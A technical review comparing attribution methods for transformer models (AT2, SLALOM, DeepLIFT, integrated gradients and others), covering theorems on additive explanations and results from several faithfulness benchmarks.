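Averaging over heads treats them all as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn one coefficient θ for each head. Their method, AT2, scores a part s of the input, such as a word or sentence, as

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · wₗₕ(s)

where wₗₕ(s) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to s, averaged over the tokens of the generated text, and the sum runs over all heads in all layers.

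To learn the coefficients, they ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding a random half or so of the input tokens each time. They then adjusted θ to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the probability of the original answer. This one-time step takes about 64,000 runs of the model, after which scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a single run.

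On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 consistently beat gradient lengths and average attention. It performed about as well as a method that removes parts of each new text dozens of times or more. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. For that model's answer about the shortest field goal in a football report, average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the answer. AT2 worked about as well with coefficients from a general dataset as with coefficients from the task itself.

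Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, and they both train and test AT2 on removals. The results therefore show that attention weights can predict the effect of removal, but AT2 has an advantage over methods that were not trained on removals. AT2 also gives each head a single coefficient for all tokens and texts, so in the example head it would give "effusion" and "ambulatory" scores with the same sign, a mistake that only other heads could correct.

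### Raw weights and scores that use them

Suppose all the values in the example head change sign. The attention weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12, but the output goes from 0.76 to −0.76, and "effusion" now lowers the predicted risk. Raw attention and rollout give the same scores as before because they use only the weights. The gradient-weighted attention scores change from 0.88 and 0 to 0 and 0.12. AT2 would need to learn new coefficients.

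Evidence about raw attention weights is therefore weak evidence about gradient-weighted attention, and vice versa. Jain and Wallace tested raw weights, so their results don't count against gradient-weighted attention. Fan and colleagues conclude from their clinical benchmark that attention is an effective tool "when leveraged properly", but gradient-weighted attention performed best in that benchmark, so their result is no reason to trust a heatmap of raw weights.

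## Can one additive score per token describe an attention model?

All the methods described so far give each token one number. Users tend to read these numbers as parts of a sum, so that a note with a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the predicted risk. Whether this reading is correct depends on which outputs the sum has to match.

### Two claims about a sum

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, treats an explanation as a small model with an on/off switch for each feature. "On" means that the feature keeps its real value, and "off" means that it takes its reference value. If x_S is the input with only the features in the set S switched on, an additive explanation predicts

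F(x_S) ≈ F(x⁰) + Σ aᵢ  (sum over the features i in S)

The paper classifies DeepLIFT as a method of this form. But for a text of 20 tokens, which has about a million settings, completeness guarantees a match at only two, all switches on and all switches off.

DeepLIFT gives each of the two effusion notes a score of 0.5. These scores are complete because they correctly sum to 1, but they don't predict the network's output for other versions of the record. With one note switched off, the formula predicts 0.5, but the network still outputs 1.

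Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n. Scores satisfy it if, for every set of n features, the scores in the set add up to the drop in output when those features are removed. Completeness is the case where n covers all features, and leave-one-out scores satisfy n = 1 by definition. For the two notes, n = 1 requires both scores to be 0 and n = 2 requires them to add up to 1, so no pair of scores satisfies both. Scores can satisfy every n only if the model is itself additive over its switches.

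### A repeated word

Attention makes accurate additive models hard to build because it averages token values. Suppose the word "good" has a value of 1. If the text is just "good", the word gets all the attention weight, and the attention head outputs 1. If the text is "good good", each copy gets a weight of 0.5, and the output is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. An additive model that gives "good" a score of 1 would output 1 for the first text and 2 for the second.

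Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, turn this into a theorem. Their additive model has the form

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

where the weight of a token may depend on its position. They prove that no transformer without position information can equal such a model on all texts up to some maximum length of at least two tokens. The only exceptions are models that are constant or depend only on the first token.

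The proof uses an input that repeats one token k times. All the attention scores are equal, so each copy gets an attention weight of 1/k, and the average of the k identical value vectors is that same vector. The residual connection also carries the same vector for every k, so the feed-forward part and every later layer receive the same input however long the text is. The output therefore can't depend on k, but an additive model's output must change with k if the repeated token has a nonzero weight. The argument works for any number of heads and layers, and for models like GPT, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

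Three premises limit what the theorem says about real models:

- The length has to vary. If every text has two tokens and "off" means replacing a word with a mask token of value 0, a head with equal weights outputs 1 for "good good", 0.5 for one "good" and 0 for none. That is perfectly additive. The theorem applies to deleting tokens, not to masking them.
- Real transformers know the positions of their tokens. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward part would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far more texts than it could store. This rules out memorizing the answers, but a network might still approximate a simple rule such as "multiply by the length".
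- BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, which the proof treats as an ordinary token. If this token has a value of 0 and the same attention score as "good", one "good" gives 0.50, two give 0.67 and three give 0.75. The output now rises with the count, though not in equal steps.

The theorem therefore leaves open whether trained transformers come close to additive behavior.

### What trained transformers do

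Leemann and colleagues tested this on artificial reviews that averaged 15 words in length and drew on a ten-word vocabulary. Each word added a fixed amount to the log odds of a positive label (the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by that of "negative"). "Perfect" added 1.5, so one, two and three copies should give log odds of 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. A plain two-layer ReLU network roughly learned this pattern. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with their usual position information, gave almost the same output however often "perfect" appeared, and extra layers didn't help.

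SHAP's scores for these transformers were too high on short texts and too low on long ones. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output and the reference output, so if repeating a token doesn't change the output, the same total is split among more copies. For example, if the output stays at 2.5 and the reference output is 0, a single "perfect" gets 2.5, and five copies get 0.5 each.

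One four-layer BERT gave log odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect". An additive model can match both outputs only if it gives "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position. BERT gave −2.6 for "worst", so an additive model that also matches this output must predict −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT instead gave 0.0, close to the average of its outputs for the two words.

These texts are unlike the training data, where a review containing only the word "perfect" is very rare. On 10,000 new reviews of the usual kind, a linear formula fitted to the transformers' outputs had a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51. The correct log odds have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers reproduced most of this variation, the linear formula left less than a tenth of it unexplained. A model that is not additive in principle can therefore still be nearly additive on most of the inputs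 it receives.

### A value and an importance for each token

The alternative that Leemann and colleagues propose, SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

This is an attention head in which each attention score depends only on the token being attended to. A token's value is the log odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines how much it counts relative to other tokens.

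Suppose "dull" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. For "the dull", the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is −2.52. "The" is mildly positive alone but has little influence next to "dull". Three runs of the model are enough to recover the scores. Running each word alone gives the values 1 and −3. The output for the pair then gives the weight of "dull" as (−2.52 − 1) / (−3 − 1) = 0.88, so its importance is 2 higher than that of "the". This exact procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues instead fit the scores to thousands of runs, either on random pairs of tokens from the text or on copies of the text with a few tokens deleted.

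On the artificial reviews, SLALOM fitted the transformers better than a linear formula did, but the size of the gain depended on the model:

| Model | Linear formula, mean squared error | SLALOM, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1 layer | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, 6 layers | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.26 | 0.20 |

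In a test on real reviews, up to ten tokens were deleted and each method's scores were used to predict the change in output. The version of SLALOM fitted to deletions had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, AttnLRP. AttnLRP was not designed to predict deletions, so LIME is a fairer comparison. Like SLALOM, LIME fits its scores to altered copies of the text, but it allows only one number per token, and it did no better than AttnLRP.

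The advantage mostly disappears when the scores only have to rank tokens. The ranking combines SLALOM's two numbers for each token into one score, v · exp(s). The table shows comprehensiveness, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the time to explain one prediction of a six-layer BERT.

| Method | Movie reviews | Yelp reviews | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.6 |
| SLALOM, fitted to deletions | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.8 |
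| SLALOM, fitted to pairs | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.02 |

SHAP gives each token one additive score and ranks tokens at least as well as SLALOM. Scores can rank tokens well even if their sizes poorly predict the effect of deleting tokens.

Leemann and colleagues justify v · exp(s) as the rate at which the output changes when a token is turned down slightly. The correct rate is αᵢ(vᵢ − F), which can be very different. For "the dull", the correct rate is 0.42 for "the" and −0.42 for "dull", whereas v · exp(s) is 1 and −22. v · exp(s) is instead a weight times a value, much like CP-LRP's relevance in a single head.

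Scoring each token's importance and value separately helps with debugging. In a BERT model for movie reviews, words such as "somehow", "anyway" and "however" had high importance and strongly negative values. Leemann and colleagues changed a review's classification from positive to negative with four small edits, including adding some of these words. The edits left the review's meaning essentially the same.

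### Complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a different theorem, which applies to many kinds of model. Methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

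Two models with one feature each are enough to see why. Let x be the dose of a drug, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 2. Model A outputs x. Model B outputs 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1), which rises to 3 at a dose of 1 and then falls.

| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |

Both models' outputs go from 0 to 2, so completeness gives the dose a score of 2 in both. If a doctor asks whether a slightly higher dose would raise the predicted risk, the answer is yes for A and no for B. Someone who sees only the score and answers "yes" with probability p is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B. Their average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as for someone who hasn't seen the score.

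Adding more features doesn't remove this limitation. If a model is a sum of one function per feature, integrated gradients and SHAP both give feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xᵢ⁰), which depends only on the values of fᵢ at the input xᵢ and the baseline xᵢ⁰. Bilodeau and colleagues build their counterexamples from such sums.

The plain gradient is not complete, but it is 1 for A and −1 for B, so the doctor can answer the question immediately from it, or by running the model once more at a dose of 2.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what question the explanation should answer, then querying the model directly.

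Their theorem is also about the worst case. It shows that the scores fail for some pair of models, not that they usually fail for trained models. In the table of rankings above, SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, yet they score 0.868 and 0.172 on the same reviews, so those two properties can't explain either result. The scores for A and B are also exactly right about what happens when a feature returns to its reference value. The theorem therefore can't explain why a complete method would do worse than a random ranking in a removal test.

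### Does DeepLIFT meet the premises?

Bilodeau and colleagues don't name DeepLIFT, and strictly speaking their theorem does not cover it. DeepLIFT is complete in networks for which it has correct rules. It is also linear in the limited sense that when a network runs two others side by side and adds their outputs, the Linear rule adds their scores.

But the theorem is about methods whose scores depend only on the function a network computes, and DeepLIFT's scores also depend on how the network computes it. Networks A and B in the section on implementation invariance compute the same function, but at the input (3, 1) DeepLIFT gives the features scores of (1.5, −0.5) in A and (2, −1) in B. A network that subtracts B's output from A's always outputs 0, but at this input DeepLIFT gives its features −0.5 and 0.5. In a network that outputs 0 directly, the features get 0 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues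 list linearity and implementation invariance as separate axioms, and DeepLIFT falls outside the theorem because it violates implementation invariance.

Even so, DeepLIFT also gives the dose a score of 2 in both models in the drug example. The same happens in any network that has a separate branch for each feature and adds up the branches, because completeness fixes each branch's score. The counterexamples therefore apply to DeepLIFT too, as long as the possible models include such networks.

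DeepLIFT software for transformers can also violate the theorem's first premise, for instance by using the ordinary gradient at products, which counts them twice. PyHealth's final rescaling corrects the total but breaks linearity, because the scaling factor depends on the whole output. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that violates its premises, but that doesn't make the method more trustworthy.

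### Scores for pairs and groups

Suppose two drugs each raise a patient's predicted risk by 0.1, and taking both adds another 0.3, for a total of 0.5. An additive explanation has to include the extra 0.3 in the drugs' individual scores. Deng and colleagues show that DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules differ mainly in how they divide such a joint effect between features that push the prediction in opposite directions. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to other methods, including Deep SHAP.

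Shapley values split the 0.3 evenly and give each drug 0.25, but stopping one drug would lower the risk by 0.4. Reporting 0.1 for each drug and a separate 0.3 for the pair gives the correct prediction, because stopping one drug removes both its own 0.1 and the pair's 0.3.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* uses pair scores of this kind, called SHAP interaction values, to interpret its results. The study relies on a fast exact algorithm for Shapley values in decision trees, which doesn't work for transformers. For a text of 200 tokens, measuring every pair by deletion gives the user 19,900 scores to read. It takes one run on the full text, 200 runs without one token and 19,900 without two. At the speeds Leemann and colleagues report for LIME, these runs would take about 16 seconds for a six-layer BERT and five minutes for a model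 with seven billion parameters.

Scores for pairs may not be enough either. Suppose three notes report the same effusion, and any one of them raises the output from 0 to 1. Starting from an empty record, each note gets a score of +1, and each of the three pairs gets −1 because the second note adds nothing. For the full record, these scores predict 3 − 3 = 0, although the output is 1. Only a further score of +1 for all three notes together corrects this, and an input of 200 tokens has more than 1.3 million possible triples.

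Scoring the three notes as one group takes much less computation and gives the group the full score of 1, but someone has to know beforehand that the notes belong together. Bilodeau and colleagues also extend their theorem to groups of features, so a group's score can still mislead about small changes within the group. A doctor who already suspects that the prediction depends on the effusion can delete all three notes and run the model once more.

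## Benchmark results for DeepLIFT and its rivals on attention models

Attribution scores can rank the right features at the top even if they poorly predict the effect of deleting each feature, and most benchmarks test only the ranking. In Fan and colleagues' clinical benchmark, DeepLIFT sometimes did worse than a random ranking.

### Hospital records

Fan and colleagues took three prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible database of hospital records: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task they trained StageNet, which has no attention, a transformer, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an attention layer added. That makes nine pairs of model and task, six of them with attention. They ran six attribution methods and a random ranking on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and gave each method one score per pair:

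comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

Integrated gradients and SHAP beat the random ranking in all nine pairs, and gradient-weighted attention beat it in all six pairs where it could run. GIM beat it in seven of nine, and DeepLIFT and LIME in six of nine each. DeepLIFT's three losses all came on models with attention, where it won three of six pairs, no better than chance. DeepLIFT beat integrated gradients in only one of nine pairs and gradient-weighted attention in one of six.

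Nine pairs are too few to blame attention for the losses. If three losses were spread at random over the nine pairs, all three would fall on attention models 24% of the time, because those models make up two-thirds of the pairs. The perfect records are stronger evidence, since a method no better than chance would win nine independent comparisons only about once in 500 tries. But these comparisons aren't independent, because all the models were trained on the same database and StageAttn is mostly StageNet.

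Some of the models were also inaccurate. On length of stay, the transformer was right for 24% of samples, compared with 59% for StageNet and 58% for StageAttn. Fan and colleagues think this low accuracy explains the one pair where gradient-weighted attention did badly. If gradient-weighted attention's single loss to DeepLIFT was on that pair, DeepLIFT must have beaten the random ranking there too, because gradient-weighted attention did. Without that transformer, DeepLIFT's record on attention models would then be two wins and three losses.

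The ketoacidosis models were right on at least 99.5% of samples, but their F1 scores were only 0.06 to 0.17. This is possible only if the condition is very rare, so nearly all the explanations for this task must concern patients the model correctly predicted would not have it. Deleting entries from such a patient's record probably changes the prediction very little, yet an attribution method that wins by a tiny margin gets as much credit as one that wins by a large margin.

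The combined score can even rank the worse explanation higher. Suppose removing the top features of either of two methods makes the model slightly more confident, so both have a comprehensiveness of −0.10. If their sufficiency scores are 0.10 and 0.50, their combined scores are −0.09 and −0.05, so the second method ranks higher although its top features preserve the prediction far less well.

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. They report that integrated gradients is 36% faster than LIME, which implies 40 to 50 hours, and that gradient-weighted attention is about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which implies roughly three hours. They recommend against SHAP and LIME for such models, even though SHAP never did worse than the random ranking.

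### Seven language models

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with older methods on seven language models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with one to nine billion parameters. They used six datasets of 199 to 300 texts each. The average text length ranged from 78 tokens for tweets to 1,184 for BoolQ. The older methods were gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and AttnLRP, which had no implementation for Gemma. They also list CP-LRP among the methods tested, but their results table has no row for it.

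DeepLIFT usually did much worse than AttnLRP and GIM. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on BoolQ, its comprehensiveness was 0.26, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. DeepLIFT beat GIM in only one of 42 combinations of model and dataset, and AttnLRP in only one of 30. Both wins came from Qwen-2.5 3B on tweets, where DeepLIFT had the best comprehensiveness of all five methods, 0.75. GIM scored 0.72 there, and the standard deviation was 0.12, so the 0.03 lead is weak evidence that DeepLIFT was better. GIM had the better sufficiency, 0.58 against 0.67 (lower is better).

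Integrated gradients beat DeepLIFT on comprehensiveness in 26 combinations, lost in 15 and tied in one. On sufficiency, it was ahead in 38 and behind in two. Twelve of DeepLIFT's 15 wins came from two models, LLaMA-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B. On the Qwen model, integrated gradients had comprehensiveness scores between 0.00 and 0.03 on five datasets and 0.40 on tweets. Edin and colleagues don't explain the near-zero scores. Using too few steps along the path could cause them, and checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output would show whether that happened.

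Their attribution table has no random ranking, although they include one when they test how well methods find the components behind a model's behavior. The omission matters because a comprehensiveness of 0.26 is hard to judge without knowing what a random ranking would score.

The published scores allow a rough comparison with a random ranking. Edin and colleagues remove the highest-scored tokens first to measure comprehensiveness and the lowest-scored first to measure sufficiency, so a random ranking should score about the same on both. A method that ranks tokens better than chance on the two measures together should score higher on comprehensiveness than on sufficiency.

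GIM does so in all 42 combinations, and AttnLRP in 28 of 30. Integrated gradients does so in 19 of 42, including all 12 with the Gemma models. DeepLIFT does so in only four, and gradient-times-input in three.

For LLaMA-3.2 1B on BoolQ, DeepLIFT scores 0.26 on comprehensiveness and 0.58 on sufficiency, so removing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than removing the ones it ranked highest. Across all 42 combinations, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency averages about −0.2, which is worse than chance. A ranking can't be reliably worse than chance unless it contains some information about the model, so DeepLIFT's rankings seem to be partly reversed.

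A few tokens could be enough to cause this. If a model fails without the first token, and a method gives that token a strongly negative score, the test removes it early in the sufficiency run and late in the comprehensiveness run. How a method handles normalization may also matter, since GIM and AttnLRP both hold the divisor constant. Nobody has tested either explanation for DeepLIFT.

Two caveats apply to GIM's own results. First, Edin and colleagues chose its softmax temperature using Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and HateXplain, a dataset of tweets labeled for hate speech, and the comparison includes both of these model-dataset pairs. Second, LLaMA-3.2 1B answered "positive" to every movie review. Edin and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation can be faithful to a model that does its task badly, but a user would learn little from such an explanation.

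### Removing equal amounts of text

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested DeepLIFT and random scores on three models that generate text: Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Three of their five datasets were classification tasks, and the other two required the model to continue a biography or answer a question about a story.

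Their test blanks tokens at random instead of in a fixed order. For sufficiency, each token's attribution score is its probability of staying in the text, so a token with a score of 0.9 stays 90% of the time. Comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities. Earlier researchers proposed this approach to make the altered texts less unnatural, but it favors methods that give high scores to everything. On movie reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and DeepLIFT's kept 20. The random scores looked better on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.087 (higher is better for this version of the measure), because they left the model more words to read.

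Huang and Chan therefore raise all of a method's scores to the power that makes their average equal a set target. For example, three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5. Raising the scores to the power 2.75 gives about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.00, which average 0.3. The tokens' ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve. Higher values are better for both measures.

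DeepLIFT beat random scores on sufficiency in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but on comprehensiveness in only eight. For the largest model, its average comprehensiveness was slightly below that of random scores (0.370 against 0.377). Integrated gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness in seven combinations, though Huang and Chan ran it with only 16 steps. Raw attention weights from the last layer beat random scores in 11. In an example from single review sentences, most methods had an advantage on sufficiency only when at least half of the tokens remained.

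They also repeated the test on the two smaller models with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that blanking a token changes what the other tokens contribute but not where the model attends. DeepLIFT then beat random scores on comprehensiveness in nine of ten combinations, compared with six of ten when attention could shift. Integrated gradients improved from five to eight. Both methods seem better at measuring what tokens contribute under the original attention pattern than at predicting how the pattern will change. This fits the suspicion that attention causes some of DeepLIFT's problems, though it seems to affect integrated gradients too.

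In a more traditional test, Huang and Chan removed or restored tokens in ranked order, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the predicted class flipped. DeepLIFT beat the random ranking in 11 of 12 comparisons.

This is hard to reconcile with the results from Edin and colleagues, because both teams ran DeepLIFT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 with BoolQ. The tokens DeepLIFT ranked highest mattered clearly more than random tokens in one study, but less than the lowest-ranked tokens in the other.

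One likely reason is the treatment of negative scores. Huang and Chan's main test needs scores between 0 and 1, so they probably ranked tokens by the size of their contributions, regardless of sign. A signed ranking would put a token with a large negative score last. A similar choice determined whether gradient-times-input beat random scores in the tests by Atanasova and colleagues. The software, prompts and reference inputs may also differ. DeepLIFT's results on Llama evidently vary with how it is applied.

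The same study introduces a new method, Grad-ELLM, which multiplies value vectors by their gradients and by rescaled attention scores. It had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. But Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then used to compare the methods, an advantage the other methods did not have. Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per movie review with the smaller Llama, compared with 0.95 for DeepLIFT and 6.45 for integrated gradients.

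### Tests with known answers

All removal tests give the model unnatural inputs. Another kind of benchmark avoids this problem by using tasks where researchers know in advance which words should matter.

Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 real sentences in which a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They tested whether attribution methods traced the difference between the two verbs' logits to the verb's subject. They included random scores, averaged over ten runs, but did not test DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. They left out integrated gradients because it requires choices, such as the reference input, that users can't tune without knowing the right answer.

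For Llama-3.2 1B, the two highest-scored tokens included part of the subject in 88% of sentences with AttnLRP and 69% with CP-LRP. The figure was 37% for gradient-times-input, 28% for the plain gradient and 24% for random scores. On GPT-2 small, the best method was ALTI-Logit (87%), which extends ALTI to the logit and holds the attention weights fixed. CP-LRP reached 74% and AttnLRP 71%, while gradient-times-input reached 26%, slightly below the 28% for random scores. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the methods rank differently between model families.

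The random scores also helped the team catch a flaw in one of their four measures, which counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had a positive score, or was outside the subject and had a score of zero or less. Random scores got 50%. AttnLRP, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit all scored lower than that on every model, although they had found the subject easily. The team concluded that the measure's assumption about signs was wrong, but without the random scores a reader might have blamed the methods.

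The known answers can be wrong. An earlier test of this kind treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, but that isn't always the subject of the verb being tested. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure of how high the subject ranks. A model might also predict a plural verb from another word in the sentence, and a faithful attribution would then point to that word instead of the subject.

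In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a made-up password in a long, irrelevant essay and asked the model for it. They then measured how much of the total attribution score went to the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. They did not test DeepLIFT. As a control, they gave every token the same score, which on average produces the same result as random positive scores.

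With LLaMA-2 7B and 1,000 tokens of context, uniform scores put 7.5% of the total on the relevant text, gradient-times-input put 12.2%, and AT2, which learns a coefficient for each attention head, put 21.2%. Gradient-times-input fell to 4.4% at 2,000 tokens, barely above the uniform 3.8%, and to 1.7% at 4,000 tokens, below the uniform 1.9%. The length of the gradient was also close to uniform at 4,000 tokens, with 2.3%.

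AT2 still distinguishes relevant tokens from irrelevant ones in long texts, so Zhang and colleagues are too harsh on some methods when they describe this as a collapse of all the existing ones. The share of the score that goes to relevant tokens falls with length even for uniform scores, because the relevant text makes up less of the input. AT2's share dropped to 6.6% at 4,000 tokens, but that is 3.5 times the uniform share, compared with 2.8 times at 1,000 tokens. On Mistral 7B with 10,000 tokens, AT2 reached nearly eight times the uniform share. The share that goes to the wrong tokens does grow with length, which matters to anyone reading a heatmap.

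Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and to words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues treat this as an error because the essay has no bearing on the password. But a model may well use a period to keep track of where sentences end, and a faithful method would then give the period some of the score.

The gradient methods did much better in the second test, which measured whether the model could still answer questions about long documents after the lowest-scored tokens were removed. When Qwen3-14B kept only a tenth of the tokens, it answered 41% of the questions correctly with either gradient method, 56% with AT2 and 3.6% with uniform scores. A method can give most of its total score to irrelevant tokens and still rank the important ones near the top.

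The team's own method, ABO, did best on both tests. It adds a number to each token's attention scores, the same in every head and layer, and adjusts these numbers to make the model's answer as likely as possible while keeping most of them small. The adjusted numbers are the attribution scores. ABO put 42% of its total attribution on the relevant text at 1,000 tokens and 19% at 4,000.

*GECOBench*, a text benchmark for measuring bias in explanations, includes DeepLIFT and two controls. One control is random noise, and the other scores words by how strongly they vary with the target, without using the model.

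### Images and DNA

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on three image models: ResNet-50 (which has no attention), a vision transformer, and CLIP (a transformer trained to match images with captions). It used ordinary photographs and ten sets of medical images, and averaged each method's rank over six measures. The 11 methods included several variants of integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT.

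A different method came first on each model. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was best on ResNet-50 but second to last on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer, was best on the vision transformer. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and reruns the model, was best on CLIP. Integrated gradients was in the middle or lower half on all three. CLIP's image network is much like the other transformer, so Kowsar and colleagues suspect that how a model was trained also affects which explanations work.

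The benchmark's lower bound was a version of integrated gradients that follows random directions, and no random ranking was included. This version still uses the network's gradients. It came last overall on every model, but on one set of tissue images with ResNet-50 it ranked third, well ahead of ordinary integrated gradients. On photographs, two of the six measures also have the same values as each other for every method, so the average rank effectively counts one of them twice.

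Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU units. On photographs, it gave the same results as the plain gradient on both transformers in tests that removed or restored pixels, presumably because those networks contain no ReLU. PyHealth's DeepLIFT has the same limitation.

DeepLIFT was designed partly for analyzing DNA, and it is still widely used for that. *Position* (2026), which calls for an end to anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods in genomics, counts it among the most common attribution methods for genomic models. Some of those models are now transformers, and DeepLIFT's success on older convolutional networks doesn't establish how well it works on transformers.

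### Where the benchmarks agree and disagree

| Benchmark | DeepLIFT included | Control | Team's own method | Best results on attention models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Random ranking | None | Gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients |
| Edin and colleagues | Yes | None for attribution | GIM | GIM, AttnLRP |
| Huang and Chan | Yes | Random scores | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness, no clear winner on sufficiency |
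| Arras and colleagues | No | Random scores | AttnLRP (two shared authors) | AttnLRP on BERT and Llama, ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Uniform scores | ABO | ABO, then usually AT2 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | No | Random integration directions | None | Grad-CAM on the vision transformer, occlusion on CLIP |

Gradient-times-input scored close to or below chance in most of Edin and colleagues' combinations, on GPT-2 small in the verb test, and in the longer password texts. DeepLIFT software that falls back on ordinary gradients inherits much of this weakness. AttnLRP clearly beat gradient-times-input in the two benchmarks that included both methods.

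DeepLIFT's ranking depends on the benchmark. It was erratic on clinical models and near the bottom in Edin and colleagues' comparison. But in Huang and Chan's tests, it had the highest average sufficiency on one of the two smaller models, by only 0.001, and was the best method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama when they restored tokens in order.

The results for integrated gradients reverse too. It never did worse than a random ranking in the clinical benchmark, yet it had almost no effect on Qwen-2.5 1.5B and beat random scores on comprehensiveness in fewer than half of Huang and Chan's combinations. It also no longer led DeepLIFT in their study, where DeepLIFT had slightly higher average comprehensiveness on all three models.

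Every team that introduced a new method found that it did best on at least one of the team's own main measures. This can happen without dishonesty, because people design their method and their test around the same idea of importance and spend more time tuning their own method than its rivals.

Results from a competitor's benchmark are therefore more convincing. AttnLRP came close to GIM in the comparison by GIM's inventors, beating it in nine of 30 combinations and tying in four. AT2 was the best of the existing methods in most of the password tests by ABO's inventors. GIM did less well in the clinical benchmark, which its inventors did not run. It lost to gradient-weighted attention in all six pairs, although PyHealth's version of GIM may not be a fair test of the method.

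Gradient-weighted attention performed best on clinical records, but none of the six benchmarks compares it with an LRP method. Running AttnLRP on Fan and colleagues' transformer would be an easy way to start making that comparison.
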